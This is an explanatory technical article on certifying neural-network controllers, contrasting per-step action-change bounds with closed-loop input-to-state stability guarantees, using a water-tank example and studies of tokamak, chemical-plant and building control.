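# Per-step action certificates and closed-loop disturbance guarantees for learned controllers

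## Learned controllers, sensors and feedback loops

A learned controller is a program that steers a physical process, such as the cooling of a building or the liquid level in a chemical tower, using a rule learned in training rather than calculated by an engineer. The rule is usually a neural network that repeatedly takes in sensor readings and sends commands to valves, pumps or coils. Sensors are never exact, and a neural network can react strongly to a small change in its input, so researchers have developed ways to prove limits on that reaction. A per-step action certificate limits how much a single command can change when the reading is off by a stated amount. A closed-loop disturbance guarantee limits how far the process itself can stray over all time. Proving the first is not enough to prove the second, because a changed command alters the process, and with it the next reading and the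 next command, while the certificate covers only one command.

### A tank, a sensor and a valve

In a simple control problem, a water tank has a drain at the bottom and a valve on the inlet, and the goal is to keep the water level at a target. Control engineers call the physical process being controlled the plant, which here is the tank. The plant's state, written x, is what one needs to know about it now to predict what it will do next. For a single tank, the state is one number, the water level in centimetres above or below the target.

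Other plants need more numbers to describe their state. *Predictive reinforcement learning based adaptive PID controller* (2025) uses two tanks in series. The inlet feeds the upper tank, which drains into the lower one, and the state is the two tank levels. *TalkToAgent* (2025) uses a well-known test plant with four linked tanks and two pumps.

The controller has no direct access to the state. It receives an observation y, the level sensor's reading, and computes an action u, the valve setting. The policy π is the rule that maps observations to actions, so u = π(y). The controller acts in discrete time steps. For example, it might read the sensor once a minute, set the valve, and hold that setting until the next reading.

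To keep the arithmetic short, measure the action by its effect: u = 1 means that the valve lets in enough water, beyond what the drain takes out, to raise the level by 1 cm before the next step. Writing x⁺ for the level one step later, the tank obeys

x⁺ = x + u.

A simple policy is to cancel half of the measured error, u = −0.5y. If the sensor is exact, then y = x and x⁺ = 0.5x. A level that starts 8 cm too high falls to 4 cm above the target, then 2, then 1, and so on.

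Plant and policy connected in this way form a closed loop, in which each action affects later observations. The loop described so far has no sensor error or outside disturbance and is called the nominal loop. *Neural Network Verification in Control* (Everett, 2021), a tutorial on proving properties of such systems, calls the loop a "neural feedback loop" when the policy is a neural network. According to the tutorial, the main difficulty is that the network's output at one step influences its input at the next.

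### How training produces a policy

Nobody needs a neural network to halve the error in a tank. Networks are attractive when the plant is complicated enough that a good rule is hard to write down, and deep reinforcement learning is a common way to get one. The policy is a network with several layers and many thousands of adjustable numbers, its weights. It starts with more or less arbitrary weights and operates a plant, almost always a simulated one, by trial and error. After each step the simulator returns a reward, a number that the designers have arranged to be high when the plant does what they want. The training algorithm then shifts the weights so that actions which led to more reward over the following steps become more likely, and the process repeats until the policy is good enough. The designers copy the network onto the real plant's computer and, in the usual arrangement, stop changing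 it. From then on the policy is a fixed function, with the same reading always giving the same action. (If the policy has a memory, the same recent history of readings gives the same action.)

*From Data to Valves* (Ali, Rehman and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller for hotel cooling valves that retrains every night on the building's own records. Each night's training may produce a new control function, and a proof about the old one would not carry over. So far the controller has run only in shadow, logging the settings it would choose for 104 cooling units without moving any valve.

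### Learned controllers on real plant

Xing, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak*, trained a deep network policy to hold a plasma at the right height. A tokamak is a fusion device that confines hot plasma in a ring with magnetic fields. The plasma in this one is vertically unstable, so without control any small displacement up or down grows exponentially. The policy reads the height and sets the voltage on one coil, between −180 and +180 volts. The reward at each step was the reduction in distance from the midplane since the previous step. Each training run lasted at most 500 steps and stopped early if the plasma strayed by 5 cm. Training took 100,000 steps in all, in a simulator that the team had reconstructed from an earlier discharge.

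The team then froze the network and used it to control the real coil during short windows in more than ten discharges. In the seven they compared in detail, the average error was typically 1 to 5 mm, about as good as with the machine's existing PID controller, the standard hand-tuned feedback rule in industry. The learned policy also used less voltage every time. It did less well outside its training conditions. In one discharge, the plasma current began to ramp down while the policy was still controlling the coil, the plant no longer matched the simulation, and the plasma drifted and oscillated more.

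A distillation tower at an ENEOS Materials chemical plant in Japan is more like the tank. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, a trade-press report from a 2026 conference sponsored by the supplier Yokogawa, describes how operators used to adjust two of the tower's valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady and recover as much waste heat as possible. Engineers trained a policy on a simulator built from plant data. For six months, operators reviewed its suggestions and typed in the ones they accepted. The policy then took over the valves and has now controlled them for more than four years.

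According to Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, the policy operates within ±5% of the target level. This is an operating figure from the supplier and its customer, not a proved bound. The plant does not rely on a proved bound, because rule-based limits, alarms and interlocks stay active around the policy and operators can switch it off. The learning algorithm differs from the tokamak's. Its name, Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming, indicates that it fits functions to data with a kernel method rather than a deep network. Gas Processing News' *Aramco and Yokogawa commission multiple autonomous control AI agents* (2025) reports that agents of the same type control acid gas removal at Aramco's Fadhili plant in Saudi Arabia.

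Good performance in a simulator is weak evidence of good performance on the real plant. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (2026) compares how far the energy supply deviated from its target under a learned controller and a rule-based one. The learned controller's deviation was slightly smaller over 90 simulated days (0.9 K against 1.1 K) but much larger over three days on the real system (3.5 K against 1.1 K). Even a good record on the real plant covers only the sensor errors and disturbances that occurred during it, and a guarantee has to cover the others too.

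### Errors in the reading, disturbances to the plant

Let d be the sensor error, so that the observation is y = x + d. Such an error is called an observation perturbation; it changes the observation but not the true state. Usually the only assumption about d is that its size never exceeds a stated number ε, say 1 cm. The error may therefore last as long as the plant runs, have a nonzero average, and depend on the state. For example, a worn gauge might read high only when the tank is nearly empty, and an attacker who knows the true level and has access to the sensor's data line can pick the most harmful error at each moment.

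Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, formally defined this threat. For every true state s, they specify a set B(s) of readings that an adversary may substitute for it, such as all those within the sensor's error range. The policy acts on the substituted reading, but the plant evolves from the true state. In their toy plant with three states, an adversary that knows the true state and swaps readings accordingly reduces the total reward of an otherwise optimal policy to zero. The adversary does not reduce the reward of a policy that acts at random, because that policy ignores its readings.

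Their analysis assumes that the adversary follows one fixed rule that depends only on the current state. They leave errors that change over time to later work, but a guarantee for a running plant must also cover such errors.

Assuming the worst case is reasonable even for an ordinary gauge, because real sensor errors are often nothing like independent random noise. When Xing and colleagues compared controllers in simulation, they gave the height sensor a wrong scale, a constant bias, a one-millisecond delay, and noise in which each error carried over about three quarters of the previous one. A constant bias matters a good deal in a feedback loop because it pushes the same way at every step.

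A load disturbance, w, is something else. It acts on the plant itself and not on the sensor: rain falls into the tank, or a neighbour opens a tap on the same pipe. At the ENEOS tower, changes in the weather play this part. The sensor goes on telling the truth about a plant that something has pushed. Zhang and colleagues separate their problem in a similar way from work in which the physics of the environment changes, or in which an opponent acts on the true state directly. With both influences included, the tank obeys

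x⁺ = x − 0.5(x + d) + w = 0.5x − 0.5d + w.

Suppose the level is exactly on target, nothing disturbs the tank, and the sensor starts to read a constant 1 cm too high. The policy responds by lowering the level by 0.5 cm. The sensor now reads 0.5 cm above target, so the policy lowers the level by another 0.25 cm. The level gradually approaches 1 cm below target, where the sensor reads on target and the policy makes no further correction.

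If the sensor is exact but rain adds 1 cm of water per step, the level rises to 1 cm, then 1.5, then 1.75, and approaches 2 cm, where the policy removes as much water per step as the rain adds. Here the policy counteracts the disturbance, whereas in the sensor case the policy's own actions caused all of the movement.

### Maximum norm, Lipschitz constant and gain

The maximum norm measures the size of a quantity with several components by their largest absolute value. For example, errors of 0.2, −0.5, 0.1 and 0.4 cm on four level sensors have size 0.5 cm. With this norm, the condition on the sensor error d is |d| ≤ ε. The size of a signal, which is a quantity followed over time, is the largest norm it reaches at any step (strictly, the smallest number its norm never exceeds).

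The Lipschitz constant L of a function is the largest ratio of output change to input change, over all pairs of inputs. The policy u = −0.5y has L = 0.5, since two readings 1 cm apart always give actions 0.5 cm apart. For a neural network the ratio varies across inputs, so a network that is nearly flat almost everywhere can still have a large L if it is steep in one small region.

Gain is a similar ratio for whole signals. It is the largest ratio of the size of an output signal to the size of the input signal that causes it, with the plant starting at rest on its target. The tank's loop has a gain of 1 from sensor error to level, because errors of at most 1 cm can push the level up to 1 cm off target. Its gain from load disturbance to level is 2. The definition uses the largest ratio because signals of the same size can have very different effects. A constant sensor error of 1 cm eventually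 pushes the level 1 cm off target, but an error that alternates between +1 and −1 cm at every step makes the level settle into a swing of only a third of a centimetre either way. Both errors change the action by 0.5 cm at each step.

The Lipschitz constant depends only on the policy, but the gain of the loop also depends on how the plant responds and cannot be computed without knowing that response.

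### How much can this action change, and how far can the plant go?

A per-step action certificate gives a proved bound U on how much the policy's action can change at a given state when the sensor error is at most ε. To find this change, one takes the set of readings the sensor might give and works out the set of actions the policy might return. For the tank with ε = 1 cm, the action can change by up to 0.5 cm, and the calculation does not use the tank's dynamics. Much of the mathematics for these certificates was developed for image classification, as Everett recounts, where a network labels a picture and the label has no effect on the next picture.

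Even if the errors never stop, the tank's level stays within 1 cm of the target, plus whatever remains of the starting offset, which halves at each step. Control theorists usually express such bounds as input-to-state stability, with one term that depends on the starting point and fades over time, and another that grows with the size of the disturbance.

A limit on each action does not by itself bound how the controlled system responds over many steps. The hotel controller that Ali and colleagues built has a hard limit, outside the learned part, that stops any valve from moving by more than 10 percentage points of its range in one step. Ten steps of that size in the same direction still take a valve from fully shut to fully open. The effect on room temperature depends on the building, which the valve limit does not reflect.

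## What a per-step action certificate guarantees

A per-step action certificate is a proof about the network itself, unlike the limit on the hotel valves. Its wording depends on whether the actions are continuous, like a valve position, or discrete, like switching a pump on or off.

### Continuous and discrete actions

For continuous actions, let B(x) again be the set of allowed readings at a true state x, here every y with |y − x| ≤ ε. A certificate at x is a number U(x) together with a proof that

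U(x) ≥ max ‖π(y) − π(x)‖ over all y in B(x).

Zhang and colleagues give this definition in Appendix E of their paper. The definition uses "at least" rather than "equals" because the exact maximum usually takes too much computation to find. A certificate of 0.5 is therefore correct even if no allowed reading changes the action by more than 0.1.

Discrete actions, such as switching a pump on or off, need another definition. A deep Q-network, a common kind of policy for such problems, estimates the total future reward if it takes each action now. This estimate is called the action's Q-value, and the policy takes the action with the highest one. The certificate at x guarantees that the action chosen at x has the highest Q-value for every reading in B(x). To prove this, one computes, for each other action, an upper limit on how far its Q-value can exceed that of the chosen action anywhere in B(x).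 If no limit is above zero, no reading in B(x) changes the action. If any limit is above zero, the result is inconclusive, because some reading in B(x) may change the action or the computed limit may be too high.

### A worked example with two neurons

Suppose the valve on the tank can raise or lower the level by at most 2 cm per step. The policy that cancels half the measured error then has to flatten out at 2 cm, and a network with two hidden neurons reproduces it exactly. Both are ReLU neurons, a common type that passes on a positive input unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. With y the reading in centimetres,

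h₁ = ReLU(y + 4), h₂ = ReLU(y − 4), u = 2 − 0.5h₁ + 0.5h₂.

Between −4 and 4 cm, h₂ is zero and u = −0.5y. Above 4 cm, the changes in the two neurons' contributions cancel as y grows, so u stays at −2. Below −4 cm, both neurons output zero and u = 2.

The simplest way to bound the output is interval bound propagation, which computes lower and upper limits through the network one layer at a time. Let the true level be 4 cm and ε be 1 cm.

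1. The reading lies between 3 and 5.
2. The input to the first neuron lies between 7 and 9, and the input to the second between −1 and 1.
3. After the ReLU, h₁ lies between 7 and 9, and h₂ between 0 and 1.
4. The smallest possible output is 2 − 4.5 + 0 = −2.5, and the largest is 2 − 3.5 + 0.5 = −1.

An exact reading gives u = −2, so the method certifies U = 1. The action actually varies only between −2 and −1.5, a change of at most 0.5. The method overestimates because the largest output in step 4 combines h₁ = 7, which requires a reading of 3, with h₂ = 1, which requires a reading of 5.

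Linear bounds avoid much of this error by expressing each neuron's limits as linear functions of y instead of fixed numbers. *Certified Adversarial Robustness for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lütjens, Everett and How, 2019) distinguishes three cases. If a neuron's input is positive for every allowed reading, the neuron is active and its output equals its input. If the input is always negative, the neuron is inactive and outputs zero. If the input z can range from −p to q, with p and q positive, the neuron is undecided and its output lies between the parallel lines qz/(p + q) and q(z + p)/(p + q).

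At a level of 4 cm, the first neuron is active and the second is undecided, with p = q = 1. The second neuron's output therefore lies between 0.5(y − 4) and 0.5(y − 3). Substituting these bounds into the formula for u puts the action between −0.25y − 1 and −0.25y − 0.75. For readings from 3 to 5, the action therefore lies between −2.25 and −1.5, which gives U = 0.5, the true value.

The cruder alternative uses only the network's Lipschitz constant L, which is 0.5 here. Two readings that differ by ε give actions that differ by at most Lε, so Lε is a valid certificate at every state. The table compares the methods at three levels, all with ε = 1 cm.

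| True level (cm) | Largest actual change in u | U from intervals | U from linear bounds | Lε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 8 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

At 8 cm the valve is already at its limit, and no allowed reading changes the action. The linear bounds reflect this because both neurons are active and their slopes cancel. Lε is the same at every state, so it cannot reflect this.

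The lines also show which readings go with which actions, information that the single number U does not include. Everett compares ways of computing the states that a small simulated plant can reach. One method first bounded the action and then applied the extreme actions at every state, which gave a set more than 650,000 times too large in area. A method that kept the linear relation between reading and action took about the same computing time, and its area was off by a factor of about 1,600.

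### What makes a bound loose

A loose bound is still true, but it may be useless. If actions range from −1 to 1, a certificate that the action changes by at most 2 adds no information, because no two actions in that range can differ by more than 2.

Larger sensor errors leave more neurons undecided, and the lines around an undecided neuron move further apart. In the example, the lower line for the second neuron falls to −0.5 at a reading of 3, although a ReLU never outputs a negative number. *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Everett, Lütjens and How, 2020) finds that this slack grows with ε and carries through the later layers. For a large error set in one of the paper's tests, the lowest score found by sampling was 0.3, while the proved lower bound was 0.16.

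Splitting the set of readings into two pieces, 3 to 4 and 4 to 5, makes the linear bounds exact because the second neuron is no longer undecided in either piece. However, halving the range of every input to a network with n inputs produces 2ⁿ pieces, or about 2 × 10²⁵ for a building controller with 84 inputs.

Lipschitz bounds are also loose because L is often replaced by an upper bound. Barbara, Wang and Manchester (2024), in *On Robust Reinforcement Learning with Lipschitz-Bounded Policy Networks*, note that computing L exactly is NP-hard, which in practice rules it out for large networks. A common substitute multiplies together the largest amplification of each layer. For the tank network this gives 1, twice the true value. The looseness also hinders training. When Barbara and colleagues used one such product bound to hold policies for the video game Pong to L ≤ 20, none of the policies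 learned to win. Policies built from a layer type with a tighter bound did better.

The code that computes a certificate can also be wrong. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, show that earlier certifiers for image classifiers could certify outputs that were not robust, and that an attacker could exploit this. One cause is power iteration, a standard routine for estimating a layer's amplification. It approaches the true value from below, so stopping early can give an estimate that is too small to be a valid upper bound.

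Training affects the bounds at least as much as the method of computing them. Zhang and colleagues added a penalty on the computed bound to the training objective. In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the average U was 0.050 with the penalty and 2.612 without it, on actions scaled from −1 to 1. The comparison favoured the ordinary policy, because they bounded it with a much tighter method than the intervals they used for their own policy.

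### Which states, which steps, which errors

For a single step at state x, U(x) compares the action taken with the action that an exact reading of x would have produced. It does not compare a disturbed plant with an undisturbed one.

In the tank whose sensor reads a constant 1 cm too high, the level settles 1 cm below target. The sensor then reads 0, so the action is 0, whereas an exact reading of −1 would have produced an action of 0.5. This difference is within the certified bound of 0.5, as it was at every earlier step. The action also equals that of an undisturbed tank at its target. Neither comparison of actions measures the 1 cm displacement.

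Many published certificates cover only the states that a policy visited in test runs. The Hopper figure of 0.050 is an average over 50 such runs, so it does not bound the action change at any particular state. Even a complete list of values along a clean run stops applying once a sensor error changes a continuous action, however slightly, because the plant then moves to a state that is not on the list.

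Bounding the change in action over a whole region requires a separate computation. The bound Lε, where L is the network's Lipschitz constant, covers all states at once. A finer method divides the region into cells and, for each cell, bounds the network's steepness over all readings within ε of the cell. Such a bound holds at every step as long as the true state stays in the region, and whether it stays there depends on the plant.

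The stated error size also needs careful interpretation, because it may not be in physical units. In Zhang and colleagues' robot tasks, ε = 0.075 means 0.075 standard deviations of each measured quantity, as recorded under an ordinary policy. Two quantities in the same certificate can therefore have very different errors in physical units. Everett and colleagues instead allow a separate ε for each input.

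The choice of norm matters most when there are many inputs. Four 84-by-84 images contain 28,224 pixel values. If each is off by at most 1/255 of the brightness range, the error is at most 1/255 in the maximum norm but can reach 0.66 in the Euclidean norm. A Lipschitz constant for one norm must be converted before it is used with the other, and the conversion factor here can be as large as 168.

For sensor noise with a bell-shaped distribution, no finite ε covers every reading. Everett and colleagues suggest setting ε to two standard deviations, for 95% confidence. That confidence applies to a single reading, so the noise in a sensor read once a minute would exceed ε about 70 times a day.

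### What Zhang and colleagues conclude from their certificates

The researchers who computed the certificates state these limits most clearly in Appendix E. They tested discrete actions in four Atari video games, allowing an error of at most 1/255 in each pixel. They certified that errors of this size would leave unchanged every action in their test runs of Pong and Freeway, 98.4% of actions in BankHeist, and 47.5% in RoadRunner.

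In Pong this also guarantees that the score stays the same, because if the error can't change any action, it can't change the run. Zhang and colleagues limit this conclusion to the starting conditions they tested, because the game starts at random and they consider it impractical to check every possible start.

When some steps lack a certificate, one would have to check every action the controller might take at those steps. With n uncertified steps and m possible actions at each, there are mⁿ runs to check. (The paper prints nᵐ, with the letters swapped.) Three actions and 10 uncertified steps give 3¹⁰ = 59,049 runs, and 20 steps give about 3.5 billion. Each run also passes through new states, which may need their own certificates.

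A missing certificate does not mean that a policy is weak. More than half of the RoadRunner actions had no certificate, yet the attacks did not lower the average score. A Pong policy trained by a different method had no certified actions and still won every point under attack.

For continuous actions, Zhang and colleagues do not claim a bound on cumulative reward. They write that it is hard to bound the change in reward from a bounded change in action, because the dynamics can be complex, and they leave the problem to future work. (A separate theorem in the paper bounds the loss of expected reward from the change in action probabilities over all states, and *CAMP in the Odyssey* (2025) obtains a probabilistic bound by a method called policy smoothing.)

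The paper's own results suggest that the size of U can be a poor predictor of how much reward a policy loses under attack. The Hopper policy had an average U of only 0.050, yet its reward fell from 3,128 to 1,202 under the strongest attack. In Inverted Pendulum, where the policy balances a pole, the average U was 0.787, and no attack reduced the reward of 1,000. Ranking the two policies by U would therefore have put them in the wrong order, although the tasks also differ in their dynamics and error sizes, so this is not a controlled comparison.

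### CARRL bounds a learned score

Lütjens and colleagues use bound propagation to choose actions rather than to check them. Their method, Certified Adversarial Robustness for Deep Reinforcement Learning (CARRL), is applied to a trained deep Q-network. At each step, it computes a lower bound on each action's Q-value over every possible true state within ε of the observation, then takes the action with the highest lower bound.

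Suppose the score of action A could lie anywhere between 0.2 and 0.9, and that of action B between 0.5 and 0.6. CARRL picks B because its lowest possible score is higher. The longer 2020 version of the work adds a certificate that bounds how far the chosen action's score can fall below the best available score at the unknown true state. This gap is at most the highest upper bound minus the chosen action's lower bound, which here is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4.

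The certificate does not limit how much the action can change, so CARRL may well choose different actions for two neighbouring readings. Everett and colleagues draw this distinction in an appendix on terminology, where they call a decision "verified robust" if no allowed perturbation can change it, and a method "certified" if it supplies a bound on the quality of its own answer.

The bound applies to the network's score at the current step. It applies to future reward only if the score predicts that reward, so the method assumes that training has made the network converge to the optimal value function. Everett and colleagues acknowledge that a real network will not converge exactly. If its scores were known to be within α of the optimal ones, one could widen the bounds by α, but such an α is hard to prove.

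Even with a perfectly trained network, an action's score is too optimistic if the sensor error persists. The score is the action's optimal value, which assumes that the policy has exact readings and acts optimally from the next step on. If the error persists, the later actions also rest on wrong readings. Everett and colleagues describe their use of the value function as "an important first step towards considering feedback loops".

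In a simulated pole-balancing task with a maximum reward of 200, an attack on the readings cut the ordinary policy's reward to 105, and CARRL restored it to 200. But with very large values of ε, a simulated vehicle that had to avoid a pedestrian drove away from the pedestrian and never reached its goal. Everett and colleagues attribute this partly to feedback, because very cautious actions can take the vehicle into states far from its training data, where the learned scores are no longer reliable.

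### How published claims are worded

Papers on learned controllers use "robust", "certified" and "guaranteed" for quite different results, but Barbara and colleagues keep their proof and experiments separate. They trained a policy with a Lipschitz constant L of at most 4 to swing up a pendulum, with torque limited to 1 newton metre in either direction. The bound on L guarantees that reading errors of size 0.11 change the torque by at most 0.44. In simulation, the policy held the pendulum upright under such errors, with small oscillations, while an unconstrained policy failed. They present the upright pendulum as an empirical finding, not as a consequence of the bound.

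Recent papers on power grids and buildings seldom report an action certificate. Chung and Zhang (2026), in *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control*, train a policy that sets inverters, batteries and transformer taps in an electricity network. During training they perturb the voltage readings in directions chosen to do harm, and they report that the policy maintains voltage stability under simulated attacks. These test results don't establish a bound on either the action or the voltage.

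Chung and Zhang's figures also show that a search for bad errors cannot replace a bound, because it finds only the errors it looks for. They describe projected gradient descent, which improves an attack over many small steps, as the strongest attack of its type. It caused the most voltage violations, 5,437 compared with 3,000 for a simpler one-step attack, but the one-step attack reduced the reward further, to −23.34 compared with −19.96. Chung and Zhang also describe earlier work on solar inverters that penalises differences between the actions for clean and perturbed readings. Such a penalty makes large changes in action less likely, but without a proved limit on those changes it is not a certificate.

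*Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings* (Ziadi, Rochd and colleagues, 2026) makes a considerably stronger, closed-loop claim. Its policy sets the heating and cooling temperatures for eight zones. The paper reports a certificate, with a margin of 2.003 °C, that the building never leaves the comfort band of 20 to 26 °C once all zones are inside it. The certificate combines a Lipschitz constant for the policy with constants for the building's response.

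The policy's constant extends observations at recorded states to nearby unrecorded states. It does not limit the effect of sensor error, because the policy in this model receives the true state. The building's constants are the largest ratios found in simulated data, so the true values could be larger.

Ziadi and colleagues make a mistaken inference in one step of their argument. They take the largest distance from any recorded state to its nearest recorded neighbour, and write that every state must lie within that distance of some recorded state. For example, if the recorded temperatures are 20, 20.1, 25.9 and 26 °C, each is within 0.1 °C of another, but 23 °C is 2.9 °C from the nearest recorded temperature.

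Another reason for doubt is that at least one zone was outside the comfort band in 15.4% of time steps over a simulated year. Some assumption of the theorem failed, unless all of those steps came before every zone was first inside the band at the same time.

A verifier can prove different guarantees depending on what it is applied to. *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training* (Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak, 2026) applies α,β-CROWN, a verifier from the same family as the linear bounds above, to the network and the plant together, so its result concerns the closed loop.

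None of these papers on grids, buildings and other controlled systems argues that a plant stays within limits merely because each action does. Readers more often have difficulty because the guarantee and the reported measurements are in different terms. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026), a review, finds that some studies report comfort as a temperature deviation and others as a predicted percentage of dissatisfied occupants. It recommends reporting violations in the same terms as the claimed guarantee. The matching measurement for an action certificate is the largest change in action under the allowed errors, and for a claim that temperatures stay within a band, it is whether they ever left that band.

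## What a closed-loop disturbance guarantee says

In nonlinear control, the most common closed-loop disturbance guarantee is input-to-state stability, or ISS.

### The two terms of the bound

Write x(t) for the state at step t and d for the sensor error. The loop is input-to-state stable with respect to d if there are two functions, β and γ, such that

|x(t)| ≤ β(|x(0)|, t) + γ(sup|d|)

for every starting state, every bounded error signal and every step t. Here sup|d| is the size of the whole error signal, the largest error at any step. The β term limits the effect of the starting point and fades with time. The γ term limits the effect of the sensor error and does not fade, because the error may go on for ever. Mironchenko (2024), in *Input-to-state stability meets small-gain theory*, describes β as the transient behaviour and γ as the deviation that remains.

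Not every function will do for β and γ. Control theorists use two classes of comparison function:

- Class K, for γ, contains the continuous, strictly increasing functions that are zero at zero. Both 10s and √s qualify. The function s + 1 does not, because it would allow the level to stay 1 cm off target with a perfect sensor.
- Class KL, for β, contains functions of a size r and a time t. At any fixed t they behave like class K functions of r, and at any fixed r they decrease towards zero as t grows. An example is 0.9ᵗr.

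Because both functions are zero at zero, a loop that starts on target with no sensor error must stay there. A trained network seldom outputs exactly zero at the target, so in practice one measures x from the level where the nominal loop comes to rest. The value β(r, 0) may be larger than r, so the level can move away before it comes back. Sontag points out in *Stability and Stabilization* that this value limits the overshoot.

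The idea comes from *Smooth stabilization implies coprime factorization* (Sontag, 1989). Sontag connected two branches of control theory, one that studied whether a system's state returns to rest and another that studied whether bounded inputs produce bounded outputs. He also proved that if some smooth feedback rule stabilises a plant, then some smooth rule makes it input-to-state stable against bounded errors in the control signal. The two rules usually differ, so the theorem does not show that a policy which already stabilises the plant also makes it input-to-state stable.

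### A loop that can amplify a disturbance tenfold

Suppose the tank drains faster when it is fuller, so that a tenth of any offset disappears at each step without help from the valve. With e(t) for whatever else raises or lowers the level during step t,

x(t+1) = 0.9x(t) + e(t).

Applying this rule repeatedly gives

x(t) = 0.9ᵗx(0) + e(t−1) + 0.9e(t−2) + 0.81e(t−3) + … + 0.9ᵗ⁻¹e(0).

If no e is larger than s, the terms after the first add up to at most s(1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = s/(1 − 0.9) = 10s. The loop is therefore input-to-state stable with β(r, t) = 0.9ᵗr and γ(s) = 10s.

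An input of size 1 can thus hold the level at most 10 cm off target in the long run, and the level approaches that limit gradually. From rest, a constant input of 1 raises the level to 1 cm after one step, 1.9 cm after two, 2.71 cm after three, 6.5 cm after 10 and 9.9 cm after 44. A single input of 1, followed by none, never raises it above 1 cm.

One can also find the factor of 10 from a single step. The rule implies

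|x(t+1)| − |x(t)| ≤ −0.1|x(t)| + |e(t)|,

so the offset shrinks whenever it is more than 10 times the current input. A function of the state that falls in this way is an ISS-Lyapunov function. In this loop it is simply |x|, but in others it can be hard to find. Sontag and Yuan Wang proved for differential equations that a system is input-to-state stable exactly when it has such a function, and *Input-to-state stability for discrete-time nonlinear systems* (2002) gives the counterpart for systems that move in steps. This equivalence is useful because one can check a single step from every state instead of every possible sequence of errors.

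The definition requires only that some β and γ exist. Sontag, in *Input to State Stability and Related Notions*, presents this as deliberate, since the theory is about whether a gain exists and not about its exact value. But an operator needs the value of γ to know whether the tank will overflow, so a proof that leaves γ unspecified establishes ISS without answering that question.

### Stability of the nominal loop

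The nominal loop is asymptotically stable if |x(t)| ≤ β(|x(0)|, t) when there is no disturbance. Setting d to zero shows that ISS implies this. For linear loops the converse also holds, but Dashkovskiy (2025), in *Introduction to input-to-state stability*, stresses that it does not hold in general.

Sontag gives the example ẋ = −arctan x + u, where ẋ is the rate of change of the state x and u is the input. Without an input, the state always returns to zero. But the pull towards zero is never stronger than π/2, about 1.57, so a constant input of 2 makes the state grow without bound.

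The tank whose valve can change the level by at most 2 cm per step has the same weakness. With no rain, its policy brings any level back to the target. If rain adds 3 cm per step, the level goes to 3 cm, then 4.5 cm, then 5.5 cm, and then rises by 1 cm every step.

Even a disturbance that decays to zero can drive a system's state to infinity. Mironchenko considers the pair ẋ₁ = −x₁ + x₂x₁² and ẋ₂ = −x₂, where x₂ acts as a disturbance on x₁. x₂ always decays to zero, and x₁ does too if x₂ is zero. But if both start at 2, x₁ reaches infinity at t ≈ 0.35, while x₂ is still above 1.4.

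An ISS loop has a stable nominal loop and also an asymptotic gain, which means that from every start the state eventually stays within a limit γ(sup|d|). Sontag and Wang proved for differential equations that these two properties together imply ISS. Sontag calls this direction "far less obvious" than its converse.

### Peak gain and energy gain

The gain defined earlier is the peak-to-peak gain, since it compares the signals' largest values. It has no β term because the plant starts at rest. It is a single ratio, whereas γ may be a curve.

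Sontag allows curves on the principle that stability should not depend on the scale used to measure the state. Suppose the tank's offset is recorded as z, the cube root of x. The physical loop has not changed, but the long-run bound of 10s on x becomes a bound of ∛(10s) on z. An input of 0.1 can then produce a z of 1, which is 10 times as large, and an input of 0.0001 can produce a z of 0.1, which is 1,000 times as large. No finite gain bounds z for every input, yet the loop is still input-to-state stable.

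Engineers also measure signals by their energy. For a signal in discrete steps, the usual energy measure is the square root of the sum of the squared values. The energy gain is the largest ratio of output to input on this measure. Teel, Georgiou and colleagues (2011) explain in *Input–Output Stability* that the peak measure suits limits on amplitude and the energy measure suits limits on energy.

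For the loop x(t+1) = 0.9x(t) + e(t), the peak gain and the energy gain are both 10. The two gains can differ in other systems. For example, if the output is the sum of the last two inputs minus the one before them, the peak gain is 3 and the energy gain is √5, about 2.24.

The difference between an energy gain and a peak gain matters most when a sensor error persists. An error of size 1 lasting 10,000 steps measures √10,000 = 100 on the energy scale, so with an energy gain of 10, the state can measure at most 1,000 on that scale. This limits the root-mean-square offset to 10, but the inequality alone also permits an excursion of 1,000 at one step, so it cannot rule out an overflow. A peak gain of 10 can, because it limits the state to 10 at every step.

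Sontag reports that a system satisfies a nonlinear version of the energy bound exactly when it is input-to-state stable, so the two kinds of bound are equivalent if gains can be nonlinear functions rather than constants. This equivalence only concerns whether a bound exists, so a numerical value from one kind of bound cannot be used for the other.

### The distance between two runs

ISS measures the distance from a fixed resting point, but sometimes the useful comparison is with the run that would have happened without the error. In a batch process, for instance, the target moves throughout. Incremental ISS applies the same kind of bound to two runs, x with disturbance d and x′ with disturbance d′:

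|x(t) − x′(t)| ≤ β(|x(0) − x′(0)|, t) + γ(sup|d − d′|).

*On the Sample Complexity of Stability Constrained Imitation Learning* (Tu, Robey and colleagues, 2021) uses a slightly weaker definition, in which one of the two runs has no disturbance.

A linear loop is ISS exactly when it is incrementally ISS, but a nonlinear loop can have one property without the other. For example, the loop x(t+1) = f(x(t)) + e(t) is ISS but not incrementally ISS when f(x) is 0 up to x = 1, rises linearly to 1.5 at x = 2, and stays at 1.5 beyond that. It is ISS with γ(s) = 4s because |f(x)| is never more than 0.75|x|. But under a constant input of 0.75, a run that starts at 0 settles at 0.75 and a run that starts at 3 settles at 2.25, whereas incremental ISS requires runs with identical inputs to converge.

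Conversely, two runs can converge to each other while both increase forever. Every run of x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + t grows without limit, although the distance between any two of them halves at each step. Tran, Rüffer and Kellett (2016), in *Convergence Properties for Discrete-time Nonlinear Systems*, likewise find that incremental stability does not guarantee that runs stay bounded. Showing that the level in the disturbed tank stays below the rim therefore also requires knowing that it does in the undisturbed tank.

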